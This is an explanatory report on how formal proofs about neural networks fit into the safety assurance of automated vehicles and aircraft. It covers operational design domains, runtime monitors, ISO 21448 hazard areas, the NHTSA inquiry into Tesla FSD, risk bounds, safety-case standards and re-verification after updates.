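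Detecting that the system has left its domain is only part of the task. For automated trucks, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) separates measuring the conditions correctly, recognising that they put the truck outside its domain, and carrying out the manoeuvre in response. It suggests tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall, which affects the remaining risk.

Conditions near a limit can also trigger repeated switching. If the ODD ends at 90% humidity and the humidity stays close to that limit, the system could leave and re-enter its ODD many times in a few minutes. A common remedy is to use different limits for leaving and returning, so a function that switches off at 90% switches back on only below 85%.

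### Switching to a simpler controller

Some systems can carry on with a backup. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes a monitor that supervises a complex function and, when necessary, switches control to a simpler recovery function. The developer can then focus the strictest assurance on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

Cima and colleagues doubt that this arrangement can generally replace guarantees about the complex function. Their example is a research aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the runway centreline while taxiing. The monitor can stop the aircraft if position sensors show that it has strayed too far or if a conventional vision algorithm's output conflicts with the network's. But stopping on a runway may be dangerous, and recognising an unsafe situation can be as hard as the original task. Even a perfect monitor would only show how often the network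 failed, without making it perform its function.

These objections are weaker for ACAS Xu, because the lookup table does the same job as the networks and the main obstacle to using it is memory. They are much stronger for camera systems, where engineers usually choose a neural network because no simple alternative works well enough.

The backup also has to be good enough for frequent use. Torens and colleagues ask whether a learned function that has left its ODD may switch back on during the same flight. A brief excursion could disable the function until landing if switching back is not allowed, but if it is allowed, the designers have to prevent rapid switching between the function and its backup.

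### How much buffer does a slow monitor need?

Suppose a car's ODD requires a visibility of at least 200 metres, and the visibility is falling by $r$ metres every second. The monitor takes a reading every $T$ seconds and, to avoid false alarms, waits for $k$ consecutive readings below its warning level. The visibility may cross that level just after a reading, so the alarm can come up to $kT$ seconds later. If the response takes another $h$ seconds, the warning level must lie above the limit by at least

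$$b=r\,(kT+h).$$

Suppose visibility falls by 4 metres per second, the monitor waits for three readings, and a driver needs 10 seconds to take over.

| Time between readings | Longest delay before the alarm | Buffer | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 41 m | 241 m |
| 5 s | 15 s | 100 m | 300 m |

The slow monitor makes the car end normal operation at a visibility of 300 metres, although its ODD extends down to 200 metres. If the sensor can overestimate visibility by 20 metres, both warning levels must rise by another 20 metres.

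Part of the buffer can lie outside the ODD if the developer has evidence for the conditions there. If the proofs and tests cover visibilities down to 150 metres, the car has another 12.5 seconds after visibility falls below the 200-metre limit. The slow monitor could then warn at 250 metres instead of 300.

No warning level helps when conditions change all at once, for example when a car leaves a tunnel and enters thick fog. For such cases, the developer has to show that the car can still reach a minimal risk condition from outside its ODD.

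## How do the unknown hazards of the SOTIF standard relate to a verified domain?

A formal proof can rule out one kind of misbehaviour in every situation its input domain describes, including situations nobody has tested. It does not cover conditions the description leaves out, such as glare from a low sun. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), sets out how developers should look for such conditions before release and keep watching for them afterwards.

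### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses vehicles that can behave dangerously even when every part works as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and assumes that the intended function is safe. That assumption is weak for a function that must interpret its surroundings. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes, although nothing has broken.

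ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which in this example is poor object recognition. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car. Several conditions can also combine gradually to trigger the same weakness.

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the system's performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, the developers never listed an uncommon road sign, which the system may then mishandle even when it works as specified. A camera whose range is too short is an example of insufficient performance.

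When the weakness is in one element, such as a camera's network, ISO 21448 calls the immediate result an output insufficiency. This doesn't always endanger anyone, because the vehicle can still brake if a radar detects a car ahead that the camera network misses. A proof about a single network can rule out an output insufficiency, but the standard defines hazards by the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

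The standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", as *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) points out. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the terms "scenario" and "hazardous event" are also ambiguous. An engineer who writes a formal postcondition has to specify when at least one behaviour is hazardous, for example by forbidding the distance-keeping car to accelerate while it is closing at 10 m/s or more.

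### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples here are for a car that uses a camera to follow the car ahead.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car ahead is clearly visible at noon | Area 2: tests have shown that thick fog hides the car ahead |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car ahead carries an odd load that nobody considered, and the camera copes | Area 3: low sun hides the car ahead, and nobody has considered it |

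Developers start by specifying the function. They identify the hazards and set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, then look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they can modify the system, restrict the function or hand control to the driver, and then update the specification. They test the known scenarios, estimate the remaining risk from the unknown ones and decide whether to release the vehicle. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring the vehicle in service.

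Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful remedy moves it to area 1. But the number of scenarios in an area is a poor measure of safety. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the probability of each scenario and the severity of the harm matter too. Developers can assess both for each known scenario, but have to rely on statistical testing for unknown ones. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure the size of the hazardous set.

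### What a proof can remove from area 3

Unlike a test, which covers one scenario, a proof covers a whole region of them. Suppose a developer has proved that a network reads a particular sign correctly at every visibility from 200 metres upwards. Nobody has tested it at 237 metres, so before the proof that scenario could have belonged to area 3 or area 4. The proof shows that fog of that density can't cause a misreading, as long as the image-formation model matches the real camera.

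A counterexample that can occur on the road exposes a failure that nobody knew about, so it moves a scenario from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous). An inconclusive verification run does not reclassify any scenario.

Ruling out a misreading doesn't make the whole scenario safe, because an unknown hazard can have other sources.

| Source of the unknown hazard | Example | Can a proof about the network rule it out? |
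|---|---|---|
| An untested combination of listed conditions | Fog together with a slightly tilted camera | Yes, if the proof varies both at once |
| A condition missing from the description | Low sun | No |
| A requirement that is too weak | A rule for dry roads applied in rain | No, because the network can satisfy the rule and still be unsafe |
| A weakness in another element | Brakes that fade on a long descent | No |

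A missing condition causes the same difficulty here as the missing air temperature did in the take-off example.

Proofs are therefore much better suited to dealing with insufficient performance than with an insufficient specification, because a verifier takes the specification as given. Writing the specification formally can still help people notice gaps in it, such as the lack of a stricter rule for wet roads.

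### Low sun on a dry road

Suppose a developer declares an ODD of "daylight, dry road" for the camera-based car. A clear winter afternoon with the sun shining into the lens is within this ODD. But the image model used in the proof varies only the overall brightness of the scene.

Suppose the car ahead has a brightness of 0.3 and the road behind it 0.6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The image model multiplies both values by a factor $b$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The network detects the car whenever the two values differ by at least 0.1. The difference is $0.3b$, which is at least 0.15, so a verifier can prove that the network detects the car for every $b$ in this range.

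Sunlight scattered inside the lens adds roughly the same amount of light, $v$, to every pixel. The camera can't record anything brighter than 1, so a pixel with original brightness $x$ becomes

$$\min(1,\;bx+v).$$

With $b=1$ and $v=0.7$, the car and the road both reach 1, and the car disappears into a white background. No permitted value of $b$ produces this image when $v=0$, so the image is outside the verified domain even though the scene is inside the ODD. The proof is still correct, and the hazard is in area 3.

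The developer might learn about it when a test car fails to detect a van at sunset. Once engineers trace the failure to glare, the scenario belongs to area 2, and they can add $v$ to the image model and run the verifier again. When the road has reached 1 and the car has not, the difference between them is $1-0.3b-v$, which is at least 0.1 when $v\le0.9-0.3b$. This limit is lowest for the brightest scenes, with $b=1.5$, so the new proof covers all permitted brightness levels only if $v\le0.45$.

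If roads produce more glare than that, the developer can choose among the remedies in ISO 21448:

- **Modify the system.** The camera could shorten its exposure until the road is only just white. The difference then becomes $0.3b/(0.6b+v)$, which is at least 0.1 whenever $v\le2.4b$. The dimmest scenes, with $b=0.5$, are now the worst case, and the proof extends to $v=1.2$.
- **Restrict the function.** The ODD could exclude driving when the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the car's direction of travel. The car can calculate both angles from its clock, position and heading, without using the camera. A limit on the sun's height alone would rule out whole months in Stockholm.
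- **Hand over control.** A monitor could measure the glare and alert the driver, who may be looking into the same sun.

The developer can combine these, for example by relying on the shorter exposure up to $v=1.2$ and handing over above that. Each choice changes the formal claim. Better exposure control changes the image model, while a restriction or handover adds an assumption that another part of the car must enforce.

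Low sun stays in the safety analysis even if the ODD excludes it. If a driver activates the system outside its ODD, ISO counts this as direct misuse, whether or not the car has a device to prevent it. Reasonably foreseeable direct misuse is a potential triggering condition, so the developer still has to consider what happens if someone drives toward a low sun with the system switched on.

The revised description also has gaps. A rule based on the sun's position misses sunlight reflected from a glass building. Real glare also produces streaks and bright spots, which a single value of $v$ can't represent.

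### The US inquiry into Tesla

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating similar failures in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which perceives the road only through cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, in Rimrock, Arizona, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car after a collision. CBT News reports that the Tesla's driver was also struggling with sun glare, which shows that one condition can impair both the system and the driver supervising it.

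By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in those it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

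Tesla already knew about reduced visibility as a category of hazard. When the company began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA is examining whether this software detects particular conditions, such as glare, early enough to warn the driver. The case includes elements of both area 2 and area 3, because engineers can know that poor visibility is dangerous without knowing which forms of it their detector misses.

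Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version may also miss degraded visibility or warn too late.

In July, the regulator asked Tesla for details that would help establish where the system works. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks which visibility conditions the system can and can't recognise, and how far away it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the detector's training and test data. The request also covers public statements about FSD, including Elon Musk's post that it "can operate in all conditions".

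In March 2026, the regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and includes a review of six more incidents. The upgrade is not a finding of a defect. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. The inquiry still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no resulting recall.

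The published documents do not mention a formal proof. They show how a regulator and a manufacturer learn about triggering conditions, but they are not evidence of how a verified network behaves in glare.

### Searching for unknown hazards

Developers can search for unknown hazards through systematic analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. One method of analysis, HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the intended behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) applies them to braking for a stationary vehicle and finds hazards such as no braking and less braking than needed. The 2024 German paper on triggering conditions uses another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to find control actions that would be unsafe in a given context.

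An analyst who starts from "less braking than needed" can ask what might hide the vehicle ahead, and may think of low sun. This takes little effort and can find a missing condition before anyone has driven the car, but it only finds conditions that someone thinks of.

Simulation is good at finding dangerous combinations of known conditions. A program can vary the sun's height, the car's speed and the colour of the vehicle ahead thousands of times overnight. However, if the simulator doesn't model light scattered inside the lens, no number of runs will reveal hazards caused by that glare. Formal proof is limited in the same way, although the simulator and the proof may omit different conditions.

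Real roads can reveal conditions that nobody thought to include, but rare hazards take a very long time to appear. Suppose hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The probability of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the probability to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

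Zero events in a million kilometres means only that the rate is probably below 3 per million kilometres. To show that the rate is below $10^{-8}$ per kilometre, or one event in 100 million kilometres, the developer needs about $3\times10^8$ kilometres without an event. A hundred test cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year would take 30 years to drive that distance. If one event occurs, the required distance rises to about $4.7\times10^8$ kilometres.

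ISO 21448 lets developers turn an acceptance criterion into a validation target, such as a test run of a set length with no hazardous behaviour. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes using an acceptable probability of a hazardous event to calculate the number of kilometres needed.

A large fleet can cover the distance quickly. Tesla has said that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so they would cover $3\times10^8$ kilometres in about 22 hours. But that figure is for the whole fleet, including cars driven by people. In addition, a lack of recorded events is informative only if the manufacturer would have noticed one. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

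The test kilometres also have to resemble those driven in service. Suppose low sun affects 0.5% of driving. A representative sample of $3\times10^8$ kilometres then includes 1.5 million kilometres of low sun. With no events, the bound on the rate in low sun is 2 per million kilometres, 200 times higher than the overall bound. Testing only around midday in summer would provide no evidence about low sun. After a software update, kilometres driven with the old version may not represent the new one.

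A proof doesn't reduce the distance required by this calculation. Even if it ruled out every failure under the conditions it covers, failures could remain under other conditions, and driving $n$ kilometres without a failure would still bound their rate only at about $3/n$ per kilometre.

These figures support an objection in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that ISO 21448 assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. The standard's clause on operation partly answers this by providing for discoveries after release. But a hazard that appears only in service may injure someone before the developer can correct it.

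### Later standards work

ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends this approach to machine learning in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO 21448 already covers insufficiencies in AI-based algorithms, but ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on deriving safety requirements for an AI component, managing its development and test data, verifying it, and monitoring it in service.

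In the glare example, a developer following this guidance could turn "detect the car ahead in daylight" into separate requirements for the network and its data, such as a minimum number of test images for each range of sun angles.

ISO is also revising ISO 21448. The work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and ISO has so far left the 2022 scope unchanged. The 2022 edition remains in force.

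## How does a proof limited to a domain enter a safety argument?

In a safety argument, a proof limited to a domain provides one side of a contract. It guarantees that the network's output has the required property as long as the inputs stay in the domain. The rest of the system must keep the inputs in the domain or handle inputs outside it. Evidence that the system does this comes from measurements and tests, and can limit the whole argument even when the proof is complete.

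### The two sides of the contract

A proof limited to a domain enters a safety argument through what engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form, one part of a system meets a requirement if an assumption holds, and another part guarantees that assumption, so the whole system meets the requirement.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies the idea to a car that must stop at red lights. The braking system's contract is that the car stops within 3 seconds once the network reports red. The network's contract covers a set of regions, each containing all images within a certain distance of a central image, and guarantees that the network gives every image in a region the same label as its centre. Together, the contracts show that the car stops for red lights whose images lie in those regions.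 They don't cover red lights whose images lie outside them, so Păsăreanu and colleagues call the evidence "conditional" and ask for run-time guards that trigger a fail-safe action.

Such guards could trigger almost constantly for a camera because, as the digit experiment showed, small neighbourhoods of known images may contain no new images. This supports Khlaaf and Ryan's doubt about using local robustness in a safety claim.

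For ACAS Xu, it is easier to check that an input lies within the domain of a proof. Păsăreanu and colleagues proved contracts for 177 regions of its inputs. One contract guarantees the output "clear of conflict" whenever the absolute differences between the five scaled inputs and a given point add up to at most 0.28. A guard can check this with simple arithmetic. But if each scaled input spans a range of 1, this region covers at most 1/2,200 of the input space. The aircraft needs other contracts or a fallback for inputs outside it.

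A complete argument needs evidence from several organisations.

| Promise | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The network satisfies $Q$ on $D$ | The verifier's result, and a check that the verified network is the deployed one | Network developer |
| $Q$ excludes the hazard | Hazard analysis and a model of the vehicle's motion | System safety engineers |
| Inputs stay in $D$ | Sensor error limits, ODD limits, records of use | Vehicle manufacturer and sensor suppliers |
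| The monitor detects departures | Tests under conditions outside $D$ | Vehicle manufacturer |
| The fallback works | Tests under those same conditions | Vehicle manufacturer and operator |

Nobody can fully establish the third promise before release. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) propose monitoring assumptions about the environment in service, because developers can't settle them until they know what the environment is. They add that software between the sensor and the component may change the data's format. Engineers therefore also have to verify that an alarm corresponds to a real violation. For example, a monitor that compared an altitude in metres with a limit in feet would fail this check.

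For the second promise, engineers can work backwards from the hazard. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the rest of the system and derives the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. This assumption can serve as $Q$. If the network is too large to verify, the system can check the network's outputs against the assumption during operation.

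### A bound on the risk

Suppose the proof completely excludes a hazard while the inputs are in $D$. The hazard can then occur only after the system leaves $D$, which happens $q$ times per hour on average. The monitor misses a departure with probability $m$. If it detects the departure, with probability $1-m$, the fallback fails with probability $r$. Assuming that every departure the system fails to handle causes the hazard, the rate of the hazard is at most

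$$q\,\big(m+(1-m)\,r\big).$$

With one departure per 1,000 hours, a monitor that misses 5% of them and a fallback that fails 1% of the time, the bound is

$$10^{-3}\times(0.05+0.95\times0.01)\approx6\times10^{-5}\ \text{per hour},$$

or about one hazardous event in 17,000 hours. Missed departures account for 84% of it.

Aviation guidance for large aeroplanes requires a catastrophic failure condition to be rarer than about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The bound is 60,000 times that limit, even with a perfect proof about the network.

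| Case | $q$ per hour | $m$ | $r$ | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $10^{-3}$ | 0.05 | 0.01 | $6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Perfect fallback | $10^{-3}$ | 0.05 | 0 | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Perfect monitor | $10^{-3}$ | 0 | 0.01 | $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Departures ten times rarer | $10^{-4}$ | 0.05 | 0.01 | $6\times10^{-6}$ |
| Monitor and fallback each fail once in a million | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ |

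With the original monitor and fallback, the system could leave its domain at most once in about 60 million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 180 million operating hours without a departure from the domain. A wider verified domain can help by making departures rarer, but further proof about the same domain doesn't reduce the bound.

The target of $10^{-9}$ applies only where failure would be catastrophic, so a network that merely advises a pilot may have a higher acceptable failure rate.

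### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that $Q$ really excludes the hazard. If hazards also occur inside $D$ at a rate of $u$ per hour, the bound becomes

$$u+q\,\big(m+(1-m)\,r\big).$$

Such hazards could come from a rule for dry roads that is too weak in rain, or from an image-formation model that doesn't match the camera. A verifier can't estimate $u$, and if $u$ is $10^{-6}$ per hour, no improvement in the monitor or the fallback can bring the total below that.

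The fallback's failure probability must apply to the conditions that follow a departure. A driver who takes over successfully 99% of the time on clear days may do much worse in low sun, which can impair the driver and the camera at once. Similarly, a monitor that misses 5% of departures into fog may miss far more of those caused by a smeared lens. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires engineers who combine probabilistic guarantees to keep the assumptions behind each one. In this calculation, $q$, $m$ and $r$ must all describe the same mix of departures.

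The formula also omits false alarms. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) treats a network and its monitor as a single unit, and notes that a monitor strict enough to reject every input would make the network safe but useless. The vehicle, however, would then depend entirely on its fallback. If the monitor raises a false alarm once every 100 hours and the fallback still fails 1% of the time, false alarms alone add $10^{-4}$ hazardous events per hour, more than the original bound.

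The bound is pessimistic in assuming that every unhandled departure from $D$ causes the hazard. Many do no harm, because the network may still give a safe output outside $D$. If only one in 100 caused the hazard, the bound would fall to $6\times10^{-7}$ per hour. The proof does not support that fraction, so the developer would need separate evidence for it.

### How to word the claim

"The network is robust in its ODD" is too broad for a safety argument. It doesn't identify the network, the property or the set of inputs. For the distance-keeping controller, a defensible version might be:

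> Version 2.3 of the network never commands acceleration when the car is closing at 10 m/s or more, provided the gap is 40 m, both cars are travelling forwards at up to 36 m/s, and the readings are wrong by at most 0.5 m/s for own speed and 0.25 m/s for closing speed. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Version 1.1 of the monitor checks the speed and gap readings and the rain sensor ten times a second, and missed 5% of departures in testing. This claim does not cover other gaps, the stricter rule for rain, brake faults or reversing vehicles, and it does not show that the car avoids collisions.

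This is much longer, but each part lets a reviewer check something. The version numbers show whether the proof and the monitor tests apply to the software in the car. The sensor limits show the radar supplier what the argument requires. The exclusions show which hazards need other evidence, and the restriction to a 40-metre gap makes clear that the proof covers only a small part of the driving task.

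For a camera, the claim should also specify the images and the image-formation model. For example, "the classifier withstands fog" could become "for each of these 300 photographs, the label stays the same at every haze level up to 0.5". The developer can then argue separately that the photographs represent the roads in the ODD.

### What AMLAS asks for

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular context. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides a way to include domain-limited robustness claims in that argument. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) divide the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument.

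Formal proof belongs to the verification stage, where the template contains three elements:

- a justification that the formal property represents the intent of the safety requirement in the operating environment
- the result showing that the network has the property
- a claim that the formal model adequately represents both the network and its environment

A verifier supplies only the second. Engineers have to argue for the other two, which correspond to the choices of $Q$ and $D$.

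The paper's worked example is a detector that must find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. An illustrative plot shows the detector's average precision falling below the required 0.90 at a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the robustness requirement is met if normal operation never reaches that level.

Whether a fog level of 0.5 covers the fog in the ODD depends on the distance to the sign. By the fog formula used earlier, a level of 0.5 at 80 metres corresponds to a visibility of about 450 metres, so an ODD that allowed visibility down to 200 metres would include much thicker fog. The detector can also miss some signs while its average precision stays above 0.90.

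AMLAS asks for a description of the operating environment at the start, and acknowledges that making an ODD complete is still a research problem. At deployment, the developer records assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs in a log. The log also describes how the system will recognise use outside its safe scope. The final argument must show that the organisation will manage violations of these assumptions throughout the system's life.

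### What UL 4600 and EASA ask for

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is also built around a safety case. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), an introductory slide deck, lists ODD violations among the abnormal conditions that a safety case has to address, so a developer's argument has to cover what happens outside the domain as well.

The standard allows a safety case to depend on an orderly environment if the ODD specifies one. But the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec requires the safety case, where applicable, to specifically disclaim operation in unstructured environments. Its example is a fire scene with a crowd in the street, hoses across the road and traffic signals not working.

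UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which link the safety case to data from service. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold on which a claim depends. The departure rate $q$ in the risk calculation is an obvious choice for the measured quantity. If the true rate were the assumed one per 1,000 hours, five or more departures would occur by chance in only about one in 270 periods of that length, so five departures would be good evidence against the assumed rate. A true rate of five per 1,000 hours would raise the risk bound to $3\times10^{-4}$ per hour. The count is likely to be too low, because it leaves out departures that the monitor missed.

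*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects such measurements to the risk model behind the safety case, which helps engineers identify the claims that new data affect. Underwriters Laboratories describes the requirements in its UL 4600 standard as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add items relevant to their own ODD.

In aviation, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2 of the Concept Paper) groups its objectives into trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. A proof about the network fits under AI assurance. The rates in the risk bound fit better under the safety assessment within the trustworthiness analysis. EASA may already refer to this guidance in individual certification projects.

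### When something changes

A safety argument can fail after release even if the network stays the same. Different changes affect different parts of the contract.

| Change | What still holds | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller domain, same network | The proof | The monitor's limits, and a fallback for the excluded conditions |
| Larger domain, same network | The proof on the old domain | The added region, the suitability of $Q$ there, the monitor and the fallback |
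| Retrained or compressed network | The definitions of $D$ and $Q$, and the argument that $Q$ excludes the hazard | The proof, and any monitor that uses the network's internal values |
| New sensor | The proof, for the readings it covers | The range of possible readings, and the monitor's performance |
| Service data outside a declared limit | The proof | The limit, the departure rate and possibly the hazard analysis |

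Suppose the manufacturer of the distance-keeping car switches to a cheaper radar whose closing-speed reading can be wrong by 1 m/s instead of 0.25. When the car approaches a stationary one at 10 m/s, the sensors may report an own speed of 9.5 m/s and a closing speed of 9. The network's formula then gives an acceleration of

$$0.1\times(28-9.5)-0.2\times9=0.05\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which violates the requirement. The old proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover a closing-speed reading of 9 m/s.

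Compressing a network can also mean that a proof about the original no longer applies. In the AMLAS example, developers train the detector with one software library and deploy it with a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification on the deployment hardware to check that the compressed detector still meets its requirements.

Data from service may show that the declared limits were wrong, as with heavy freighters that exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, or reveal an unlisted hazard. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. More verification of the original property would not have revealed this problem. Its discovery led the developers to revisit their original hazard analysis.

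### How much of a proof can developers reuse?

When a larger domain or a changed network needs a new proof, a verifier can often use the earlier work to finish sooner.

In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) save the range of values that each layer can produce in the original proof. For a larger domain, they check whether the values after the first few layers still fall within the saved range. If they do, the rest of the proof applies unchanged. In their example, both inputs originally lie between −1 and 1, and the saved upper limit for one neuron is 12. When the inputs can reach 1.1, a rough calculation gives a limit of 12.4, which is too high, but an exact one gives 6.2, so the old proof still works.

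Cheng and Yan tested reusing an earlier proof on a tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. Checking a larger domain took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time, and checking a slightly retrained network took between 4.19% and 37.52%, with the parts of the problem running in parallel. These savings apply to a simplified problem, because they verified only the later layers of the network and defined the domain by values inside it, not by camera images. They point out that in the worst case, none of the old proof is reusable.

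*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that verifies an updated network by reusing the way a verifier split the original problem. It keeps the splits that helped and drops those that didn't. On average, it was 3.8 times as fast as an existing verifier on ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers. It produces a complete new proof, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the updated network behaves like the original.

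Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, reuse the solver's earlier search in a similar way. When they enlarged the radius around an image and the network still classified it robustly, this reuse cut the average time for one small network from 538 to 16 seconds. Reusing work from a different network cut the average time by 64%, but only 54 of 133 cases ran faster and 43 ran slower. They used a general-purpose solver instead of a leading verifier, so the savings may be smaller in practice.

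For some networks, little of one proof can be reused in another. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that save intermediate results from one proof and apply them to related ones. These methods work poorly when the neurons left undecided between active and inactive differ from query to query, because a saved result general enough to cover them all is usually too loose to prove anything. A developer planning frequent updates should therefore measure how much computation re-verification takes on the actual network before relying on re-verification.

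The analysis of the physical system can be easier to keep when the network changes. Teuber and colleagues analyse the vehicle's motion once and use the requirement they derive from it for every later network. Their tool found a large cruise-control network unsafe. After the network was retrained, the tool certified it everywhere except in one region, which they would leave to an emergency-braking controller. The contract then makes the rest of the system responsible for that region, and the developer needs evidence that the car recognises it and brakes in time.
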